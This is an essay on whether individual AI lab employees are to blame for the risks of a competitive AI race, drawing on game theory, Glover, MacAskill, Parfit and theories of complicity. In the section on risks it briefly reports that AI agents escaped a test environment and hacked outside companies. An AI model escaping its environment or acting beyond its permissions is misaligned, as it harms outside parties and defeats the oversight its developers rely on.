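# Moral Responsibility of Individual Developers in a Competitive AI Race

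## The AI race and the question of individual blame

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many of the people building them believe the result could be catastrophic. In July 2026, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories did not promise to stop building AI, and their labs continued to build it. Their position is a new case of an old problem in moral philosophy: whether people are to blame for a danger they help create but none of them could remove alone, and what they ought to do about it.

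### Who is racing, and what they risk

A participant in the race is anyone whose work, decisions or money help a lab compete, such as a founder, executive, engineer, investor or donor. Some engineers make models more powerful, which is called capabilities work, while others try to make them safer (though a safer product may also sell better). In August 2026, *四位掌权者，四种命运*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with SpaceX, as the four American leaders. By late November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) showed Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the lead, with the same model score and valuations of more than a trillion dollars each. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) also counted two leaders but put OpenAI in a "down-round trap", meaning that it might have to raise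 money at a lower valuation than before. Axios reported that Chinese labs are closing the gap by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Together, these people risk harm far beyond the industry, whether because someone misuses a powerful system or because its makers lose control of it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the next five years, assuming no new safeguards. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from competitive dynamics, in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems to get ahead. The threshold for "catastrophe" was fairly low by the standards of this debate (a financial loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths), so these are not odds of extinction. Some insiders do estimate those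 odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He wrote this in a summer when OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies.

### Blame and duty, excuse and justification

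The word "responsibility" covers both blame for what someone has done and a duty to do something next. Suppose a tenant forgets a running bath and water comes through the ceiling below. The tenant is to blame, but a neighbour who is at home and knows where to shut off the water has a duty to do so, despite having done nothing wrong. Blame and duty often fall on the same person, but an argument about one does not settle the other. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel who was most responsible for addressing AI risks, the experts pointed to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers defined responsibility by who can act, who should act, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Their finding is therefore about duty, and an expert could agree with it and still think that no engineer has done anything blameworthy.

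People can reject blame by offering an excuse or a justification. Take a driver who goes through a red light. If the brakes failed without warning, the driver has an excuse: going through the light was wrong, but the driver is not at fault. If the brakes worked, the junction was empty and a passenger was bleeding to death, the driver has a justification, because going through was the right thing to do, all things considered. Other drivers may rightly copy a justified act, and bystanders may rightly help with it. An excuse protects only the person who has it, and that person can lose it, as the driver would by taking the same car out the next day without repairing the brakes.

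Defences of AI work can easily shift between justification and excuse. A developer who says "A worse company would otherwise lead" is justifying the work by claiming that competing was the right choice. "The pressure was too great for anyone to resist" is an excuse, since the speaker concedes that the work was wrong. "It would have happened without me" can be either, depending on whether the speaker means that the work did no harm or that the harm is not their fault.

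### The race as a game

The usual explanation for why labs keep racing when they would rather not comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple example, two equal labs each choose either to race or to restrain themselves by slowing down or accepting limits. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for each lab, with Lab 1's payoff first.

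| | Lab 2 restrains | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Lab 2 holds back, Lab 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab 2 races, Lab 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, and Lab 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Trust does not help, because even a lab that was certain its rival would hold back would gain by defecting, that is, by refusing or breaking a restraint that would be best if everyone observed it.

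The payoff of 4 in that table is for a lone racer that collects its prize safely. If the racer instead sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that it would count as a loss of 20, its expected payoff falls to 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.

| | Lab 2 restrains | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now Lab 1 does better to hold back if Lab 2 holds back (3 against 2), and better to race if Lab 2 races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither lab gains by switching alone. If a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 3*r* from holding back and 2*r* + (1 − *r*) from racing, so holding back is in its own interest when *r* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives the lab a higher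 payoff whatever the value of *r*.

A disaster of this kind would spare nobody, so it should arguably lower everyone's payoff, not only the lone racer's. Taking the same 2 points from every payoff in which anyone races leaves a lone restrainer with −2 and mutual racers with −1, and the choices stay the same. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that are both harmed if either accelerates. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can stand in for people at most or all mental work. The country that gets there first receives *A*, the other receives the smaller sum *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses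 *c*. When the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, for example, the game changes from one to the other at *c* = 2.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race becomes an assurance game, in which a lab does best to stop if its rival has stopped, at a lower risk of catastrophe than people often suppose. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, a lab whose rival has stopped should stop too once the chance of catastrophe passes 1/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for *k* = 1 and 10% for *k* = 9. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a lab whose rival has stopped has nobody to lose to. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have each put the odds of an AI takeover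 at 10% or more. On those odds, anyone who thinks that catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good is in an assurance game. One reader replied that *k* might be small for a lab leader who hopes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will arrive in time to save that leader from dying of old age.

Most of these models concern states, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two purely profit-seeking firms that want to avoid a disaster only because it would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone). At moderate risk, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing themselves, and at high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival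 notices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and that a state far behind may race even when the leader would rather pause. If labs behave the same way, the dead heat that Parekh described makes them more tempted to race.

Some participants may be in neither game because they would rather everyone raced, a situation game theorists call a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind: in each round, two careless players earn 2 each and two careful ones earn 1. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 points each, while two careless ones each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Racing together is therefore better for both until the chance of disaster passes about 13%. The lab leaders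 cannot easily claim to be in a deadlock, given what they have said. Axios reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said pacing AI as it becomes more capable is "in everyone's interest". Such statements are easy to make, though, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had also worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits, according to Axios.

### Why the choice of game matters morally

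The payoff tables count only the labs' interests, so anyone else's death or ruin matters in them only as far as a lab cares about it. Even a true prisoner's dilemma therefore shows only that restraint is against a lab's own interests, and many duties go against the interests of those who have them. The dilemma does give some support to an excuse, because a lab that pauses unilaterally, with no promise that others will follow, is worse off for it whatever its rival does.

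In an assurance game the excuse is weaker, because racing is the better choice only for a lab that expects its rival to race. That expectation may be careless or convenient, so it is fair to ask an executive what evidence there was that the rival would refuse to stop, whether the lab ever offered to stop if the rival did, and whether it let anyone check. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a believable promise to cooperate if the other side does can be enough to get both players in an assurance game to hold back. A lab that never made such an offer has a weaker excuse than one whose offer was refused. The payoffs also depend partly on what the players want, so an executive who is in a prisoner's dilemma only because of a very strong wish to win cannot treat that wish as outside pressure.

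Abraham and colleagues also assume in their models that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that holds back alone removes none of the danger. The moral argument needs to examine this assumption, which they list among those that further work might change. If two reckless developers are more dangerous than one, a developer that pauses alone does some good even when its rival continues.

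### Whether the race has to be run

All of this assumes that a rival is racing. Axios quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Altman and Amodei have both tied a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI first. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI and that the real race was among American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds it far from clear that the US and China are racing, and warns that talk of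 a race could start one. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, denies that there is any finish line or prize for coming first.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing toward superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan to reach it with more than $53 billion of investment. Public documents are also an imperfect guide to what a government intends. But the doubt about China matters for blame, because a lab that excuses itself by saying a rival won't stop has to be right about which rival that is. If the rival is another American lab, its leaders may well have said publicly that they want to slow down too.

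An individual employee is in a different position, since the players in these games are whole labs or whole countries. An engineer who resigns does not move Lab 1 from one row of the table to the other; the lab hires a replacement, or the team works a little more slowly. This is the basis of the most common defence, "I could not have changed it, so I am not to blame." Its premise is counterfactual irrelevance, the claim that the outcome would have been the same had this participant abstained. Critics may grant that no one person can stop the race and still hold that each participant must abstain from the work, coordinate with colleagues so that many can stop together, or work for restraint that binds every lab. The defence is about blame and the reply is about duty, so up to a point both could be true, as they are of the neighbour in the flooded building, who did not cause the leak but still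 has to shut off the water. They conflict over a participant who knew the danger, kept building, and neither coordinated with colleagues nor worked for restraint.

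## The excuse that someone else would do it anyway

An engineer who says that powerful AI "would happen anyway" is relying on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will build the system whether or not I help.
2. So my help changes nothing.
3. An act that changes nothing harms no one.
4. An act that harms no one is not wrong.
5. So I do no wrong.

People call this an excuse, but strictly it is an attempted justification. The step from 1 to 2 is already weak, because one person's work can make a system that is certain to arrive come sooner or with worse safeguards. Every murder victim would have died eventually, but nobody thinks this acquits the murderer. The justification therefore works only if the same system would have arrived at the same time, and with the same dangers, without the engineer.

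### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). The paper opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that somebody else would otherwise do the work. Glover notes that the same argument would permit working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else is always willing to do it. Even so, he finds the argument very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly by their results, as consequentialists do.

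Part of the answer is that "no difference" often means "a very small difference". Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, feeling some moral unease, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit leaves with a clear conscience because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole, so if 100 such acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it.

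Elections are different, because a vote that does not decide the winner has no effect on who wins. AI development resembles both an election and a power shortage. Progress is mostly gradual, so a little more work brings each new model a little sooner, just as one more heater makes a blackout a little longer. Whether a model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe may depend on a threshold, but nobody knows where it lies, so an engineer can seldom be sure that their work stays below it.

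Glover thinks that asking "What if everyone did that?" fails as a reply to the scientist. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair description of the scientist's choice has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. With that fact included, the question gives the same answer as asking what happens if this one scientist accepts. Ignoring how others will act can be disastrous. For example, a country that disarms without considering how its rivals will react may be destroyed.

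Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down the job can look for useful research instead, while the other applicants probably weren't choosing their work for its social value. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible has to keep up a pretence that may spread to the rest of their life. Some of these effects can reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, each sale lowers confidence, which leads to more sales. Resignations from a lab might also spiral if each made the next one easier, though it is hard to predict where a spiral will start.

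Side effects do not always favour refusal. Glover describes an obscure scientist, offered a weapons job, who has a large family and almost no prospect of other work, and whose refusal would influence nobody. A consequentialist may have to accept that this scientist should take the job. Few engineers at frontier labs are in that position, since their skills are in demand and their colleagues would notice if they left.

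Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover names their rule after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover doubts that this is a good rule. It can let people keep a clear conscience while others suffer for it, and it depends on the disputed view that causing harm is worse than knowingly letting the same harm happen. Glover adds that we can admire someone who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake.

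### Replaceability and its limits

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, bases career advice on the idea that someone else would do the job anyway. Suppose a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine. The worker is highly replaceable, so taking the job saves only one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. MacAskill imagines a graduate named Sophie who becomes a petrochemical engineer to give away much of her high salary. If she had refused, someone else would have taken the job, and there is no reason to think that she will cause more carbon emissions than that person would have. Nobody is worse off because of her choice, and the people who receive her donations are better off.

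MacAskill's argument permits much less than the engineer's. Taking the job is better than refusing it mainly because Sophie donates, which the typical petrochemical engineer would not have done. If she would do more harm than her replacement, MacAskill requires that the harm be only a side effect and that the benefits be significantly greater. He also excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. The paper covers only which career does the most for others, not what anyone is obliged to do.

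The excuse is especially weak for a talented capabilities researcher. A lab tries to hire the person who will do most to improve its models, so if more capable models are the danger, the best candidate does more harm than the runner-up would. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories badly. An AI researcher who does excellent work could hardly claim the same defence.

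MacAskill also considers the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them. If George refuses, a more zealous person will take the job. MacAskill grants that George's deepest commitments may give him a strong reason to refuse anyway, but replies that many people choosing a career have no such commitments, and that others can serve theirs from inside an industry they dislike. Friedrich Engels, for example, worked for a capitalist firm and used his earnings to support Karl Marx. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can't easily claim to have no relevant commitments, so they would have to argue that they are more like Engels than George, and say what their work inside the lab achieves.

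80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, later apologised for having made replaceability look simpler than it is. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), by the other co-founder, Benjamin Todd, says the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not by how much. If half of the harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still due to the person who took the job, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The organisation's default advice later became stricter. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even for someone who expects to do more good overall and believes that a replacement would step in.

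### How complete is replacement?

Todd gave several reasons why a replacement seldom cancels out a person's effect. The employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary. The person who got the offer was the top candidate and will probably do better work than the next one. And whoever would have taken the job is now free to work somewhere else. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* adds that when a skill such as machine learning is scarce, important jobs stay unfilled, so even a person who beats several other applicants frees one of them to fill a vacancy elsewhere.

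Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate would add 10 units of progress in a year at a lab, and the runner-up would add 9. If the candidate declined, the lab would have an 80% chance of hiring the runner-up, who would otherwise do 5 units of similar work at a rival lab. If the candidate accepts, the two of them produce 15 units. If the candidate declines and leaves the field, the expected total is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 units. Accepting therefore adds 6.8 units, whereas comparing only what each would do in the job gives a difference of 1. The rival might fill the runner-up's old post, which would reduce the 6.8, but that recruit would also have to be drawn from other work.

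In an interview with 80,000 Hours from around 2024, an Anthropic employee said the bottlenecks in AI progress were people and time, rather than data or computing power. The balance may have changed since, but where people are the bottleneck, one more good researcher speeds things up. A few may have mattered a great deal. Alec Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model when it was far from obvious that training ever larger language models would lead to general-purpose AI. Another team might have taken the same path a month or several years later, and nobody can now find out which. Most engineers will not have as much influence as Radford, but his colleagues did not know beforehand which of their projects would change the field.

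Participants who discount the harm they do because someone else would do it also have to discount the good they do in the same way. Some say that their capabilities work does little harm because others would do it, and that their presence does a lot of good because they care about safety. Both can be true, but only if there is a reason a replacement would do as much harm but less good. MacAskill had such a reason in Sophie's case, since few petrochemical engineers give most of their income away. A lab employee needs one too, and being more worried about AI than most colleagues is part of one only if the worry changes what the lab does.

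### A one-in-ten-million chance

If others would not fully replace an engineer who quits, the engineer's remaining defence is that the difference is too small to matter. Parfit (1984) answers this in *Reasons and Persons* with the case of a nuclear engineer. It may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but it is not irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million. If designers ignored every risk of that size, in every component of every reactor, there would soon be a disaster. Parfit's rule is to multiply the size of each possible effect by its probability, however small.

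Suppose one person's work raises by one in ten million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. This adds 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800 expected deaths. The work will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone dies, but on Parfit's rule, taking that risk with other people's lives is as bad as causing 800 deaths for certain.

A one-in-ten-million increase in risk is less far-fetched than it sounds. Suppose that if dangerous AI arrived a year sooner, leaving a year less to prepare, the chance of catastrophe would rise by one percentage point, and that shorter periods count in proportion. Then a person adds one in ten million by bringing dangerous AI forward by a hundred-thousandth of a year, or a little over five minutes. It would also be a mistake to divide the 800 deaths among the engineer's colleagues, because what matters is the whole difference a person's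 act makes, and 800 is already the difference made by the engineer's act. As *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) explains, following Parfit, if two people together save two lives and neither could have saved anyone alone, each should count the full two lives.

The same work may also have benefits, which have to be counted. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine, getting it five minutes sooner would save about 100 lives. The table shows how the result changes with different guesses about how getting AI a year sooner affects the risk.

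| Effect of arriving a year sooner on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from five minutes' haste | Lives saved by earlier medicine | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1 percentage point | 800 more | 100 | 700 more deaths |
| Up 0.1 percentage points | 80 more | 100 | 20 fewer deaths |
| Down 0.1 percentage points | 80 fewer | 100 | 180 fewer deaths |

The bottom row applies to someone who thinks that haste lowers the risk, perhaps because a more careless rival would otherwise get there first. Nobody can measure the figure in the left-hand column, and changing it by a factor of ten is enough to turn a serious wrong into a modest good deed. A consequentialist can therefore condemn or approve the same job, depending on the figure they assume, and do the arithmetic correctly either way.

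Some guesses are still more reasonable than others. 80,000 Hours warns that people who think a harmful job has unusually large benefits are probably overestimating them, and that they should be most suspicious when they gain money, status or influence from the conclusion, as lab employees generally do. Benefits that only slightly exceed the harms may not be enough either. MacAskill thinks it would be wrong to bomb a factory if this killed 100 civilians as a side effect and saved only 101 others. 80,000 Hours suggests, very roughly, that the benefits should be two to five times the harms when the harms are a side effect, and perhaps 100 times when they are a means to the good result. In the middle row of the table, the benefits are only 1.25 times the harms, so the job remains hard to justify by that standard.

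Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* holds that such a job is the best option for some people. It also warns that some of the roles might be extremely harmful, and it advises anyone who joins to be ready to leave.

### When no single exit changes anything

Suppose an engineer could be certain of making no difference, because so many people are working on AI that any one of them could leave without changing when it arrives or how dangerous it is. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Given what the other did, neither shooter made the victim worse off. If an act can be wrong only because of its own effects, neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts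 that together harm people. If Parfit is right, step 4 of the engineer's argument is false.

Parfit applied the same principle to the Harmless Torturers, 1,000 people who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of 1,000 victims. The victims end up in agony, though no single torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. The victim of the shooting would also have survived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with it. Parfit's solution was to count only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which picks out the two shooters. This is less helpful for an industry with, say, 10,000 engineers, of whom 6,000 would be enough to build the system. Any 4,001 of them could prevent it by leaving, and nothing distinguishes one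 set of 4,001 from another. Parfit saw a similar problem in a rescue that needs four people and gets five. He added that nobody has a moral reason to join a group doing good if it has, or would then have, more members than it needs. But a matching rule for harm would excuse both shooters, since each could say that the other was already going to fire.

Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects". On this later view, the two shooters together acted wrongly, but only individuals can deserve blame, and how much each deserves depends on what they believed and intended. Two strangers who each set out to kill are both guilty of attempted murder, whichever bullet killed the victim. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because at that point neither would have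 acted without the other and the death was not yet overdetermined. Similarly, if people found a lab together and none of them would have done so alone, they cannot call its work inevitable when they agree to start it.

Most engineers join later and don't conspire with anyone. Parfit argued that people in this position have reason enough to abstain if doing so can't make things worse and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will also abstain for things to improve. But an engineer who abstains usually gives up something, such as a salary or the chance to do safety research inside the lab. The engineer then has to judge how likely it is that enough others will abstain too, just as a lab in an assurance game has to judge whether its rival will hold back.

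*Overdetermination and Obligation* makes a different objection to Parfit's original view, holding that the intentions of the people who act separate right from wrong in these cases. By that test the engineer looks much better than the shooters, who want their victim dead. Still, someone can gravely wrong others by risking their lives without wanting them to die, as a drunk driver does. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Petersson defends Parfit's original point that the effects of a single act are not all that matters, but without treating mere participation as good or bad in itself.

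An engineer who is perfectly replaceable can answer the complaint "I would have been safe without you," but not the complaint "You helped do this to me." As 80,000 Hours points out, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. The victim loses only a moment of life but still has a complaint against the shooter. Whether an engineer who is one of thousands owes the same kind of answer depends on complicity, which may not require having made a difference.

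## Complicity: being to blame for what a group does

Complicity is blameworthy contribution to, or participation in, a wrong that someone else or a group commits. Someone can be an accomplice to a burglary only if there is a burglary, so anyone who calls lab employees complicit has to say what wrong the lab is committing. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the wrong usually cited is that the labs already expose everyone to a grave risk without their agreement, which is said to be wrong even if no harm ever comes of it.

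### Risking lives without asking

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, defends that answer with the case of a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver and the family of three in the back. The driver asks the passengers, and they refuse. Suppose another driver jumps without asking and lands safely. The passengers can still complain that the driver had no right to gamble with their lives.

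Häggström, a mathematician, thinks a lab head deciding whether to release a powerful new model has even more reason to hold back. The model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but it risks the lives of eight billion people instead of four people, nobody knows the odds, and the lab has not asked the people at risk. He sees a precedent in the Manhattan Project. Its physicists thought the first atomic test was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead without ruling it out. Ignition later turned out to be impossible, but that does not clear them, because they didn't know it at the time.

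Putting others at risk cannot always be wrong, however. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people endanger others whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu in conversation. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter. Driving also differs from AI development because drivers impose similar risks on one another, under rules that voters can change, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. AI has few such rules so far, and the risks look much larger. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave five kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. That level of risk would be intolerable under many frameworks for governing risk.

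Defenders of the labs can reply that the expected benefits are worth the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might save humanity from other dangers it faces anyway. A commenter on Häggström's blog would take a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a 99% chance that everyone, now and in future, lives a good life of 1,000 years. Häggström puts the present risk well above 10%. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model. If every release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

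These sums also leave out consent. A surgeon who is sure an operation is worth a 2% risk of death still may not perform it on a conscious patient who hasn't agreed. Häggström concedes that individual consent does not work for a whole society, because if every person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. The expected benefits may give those voters good reason to accept the risk, but they don't entitle a company to accept it for them.

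People who think the risk is tiny, or that governments have in effect agreed to it by letting the labs continue, will deny that the labs are doing anything wrong for employees to be complicit in. For everyone else, a lab does wrong as soon as it creates the risk, and its employees can be complicit even if disaster never comes.

### Joining in or making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that people can be accountable for a group's wrong even if the outcome would have been the same without them. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* explains that Kutz's theory rests on what he calls a participatory intention, which is a person's intention to do their part in something that a group does together. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each is doing their part, and afterwards both can say "We had a picnic." In the same way, everyone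 who flew in a large bombing raid can say "We burned the city," even if the fire would have been just as bad with one plane fewer. Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

People can be accountable without deserving severe punishment. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies the theory to the killing of civilians in war and concludes that those involved owe an account of what they did and ought to feel deep regret. It also stresses that, for Kutz, complicity adds to the ordinary responsibility of someone who directly causes harm. A pilot whose bombs kill a family therefore has more to answer for than one whose bombs miss.

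Kutz also applies the principle to companies. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large firm and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may have doubts about the firm's aims but is complicit in the sale of the mines by continuing to work with the firm. A clerk who ships the mines is less involved than the engineer, and the vice president in charge of the sales is more involved.

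Employees often leave the harmful part out when they describe their work. In another of Kutz's examples, a pacifist named Miriam does research in a university lab, funded by the US Defense Department, on technology that is likely to end up in weapons. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not plausibly keep up any other view of it. Pauer-Studer objects that this depends too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves so well that they could keep up another view without strain. Both agree that self-deception should not excuse anyone, but Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz's theory lacks the means to rule out that excuse.

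Pauer-Studer proposes to test whether a person's account of their job can be true, given what the organisation does. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's own courts who took real risks to prosecute SS officers for corruption and for unauthorised killings in the camps. Morgen did not intend to further the SS's worst crimes, and he was shocked to discover the mass murder of Jews. But he saw himself as a judge serving justice, and no judge could serve justice in a court system that answered to Heinrich Himmler, who had ordered the worst of the crimes. Pauer-Studer concludes that Morgen was complicit despite his intentions. Her test works best on people who claim that their work serves a high purpose. A researcher who says "I'm here for the money" makes no claim that the lab's conduct could show to be false, so something like Kutz's theory is still needed to explain why that researcher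 is to blame.

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that no one can be complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. Someone who pays a hitman does not kill the victim, but does cause the death through what the hitman does. In Gardner's view, all accomplices make their difference through the acts of others. Help that has no effect on the wrongdoer is only a failed attempt at complicity, much as attempted murder is not murder, though the attempt may still be wrong.

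This seems to excuse anyone whose help was unnecessary, such as a person who lends tools to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner denies it, using the example of an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. The dealer has made his own deals and prevented similar deals by his competitors. He cannot simply cancel one against the other, because he has to answer for his own deals in a way that he does not answer for theirs. He can cite the deals he prevented as a justification only if preventing them was his reason for dealing. The same condition applies to an engineer who says that a more reckless person would otherwise have had the job. That can justify taking the job only if keeping such a person out was part of the engineer's reason for taking it, and most people take jobs for other reasons.

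Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that adding one's own act to the world is not the same as causing something. If someone greets a murderer who is on the way to the crime, the world now contains a murder preceded by a greeting, but the greeting is not complicity. However, someone who hands a killer a spare rifle is an accomplice even if the first rifle works. Kutz therefore requires only that the help could have contributed. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* agrees with Gardner that complicity requires a causal link, and argues that a theory with this requirement can still deal with overdetermined harms.

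Kutz and Gardner would disagree about a researcher who spends a year on a method the lab then throws away. Kutz could call this researcher complicit in the model the lab releases, because the work was part of a joint effort to build it. Gardner would say the researcher tried to help and failed, unless the failure taught the lab something. Most people at a frontier lab contribute something their colleagues use, so the dispute matters less there than in the case of the spare rifles.

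### Measuring a contribution

Neither theory does much to determine how much blame each person deserves. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set a low threshold for complicity and then distinguish degrees of it. People are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to a wrong and know, or should have known, that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. They need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in. Lepora and Goodin think Kutz confuses contributing with participating. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

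Above that threshold, blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how far the person is responsible for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, puts this into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility appears in both terms, so someone who acted under duress, or could not have known what they were contributing to, gets no blame. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Sam is more to blame, even though Jim does the worse thing. Shared purpose is added separately, so a person who dislikes the plan can still be to blame for contributing to it. At a frontier lab, hardly anyone wants to endanger the public. The staff may share a willingness to build the model despite the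 danger, and most of the difference in blame between them will come from how much they contribute.

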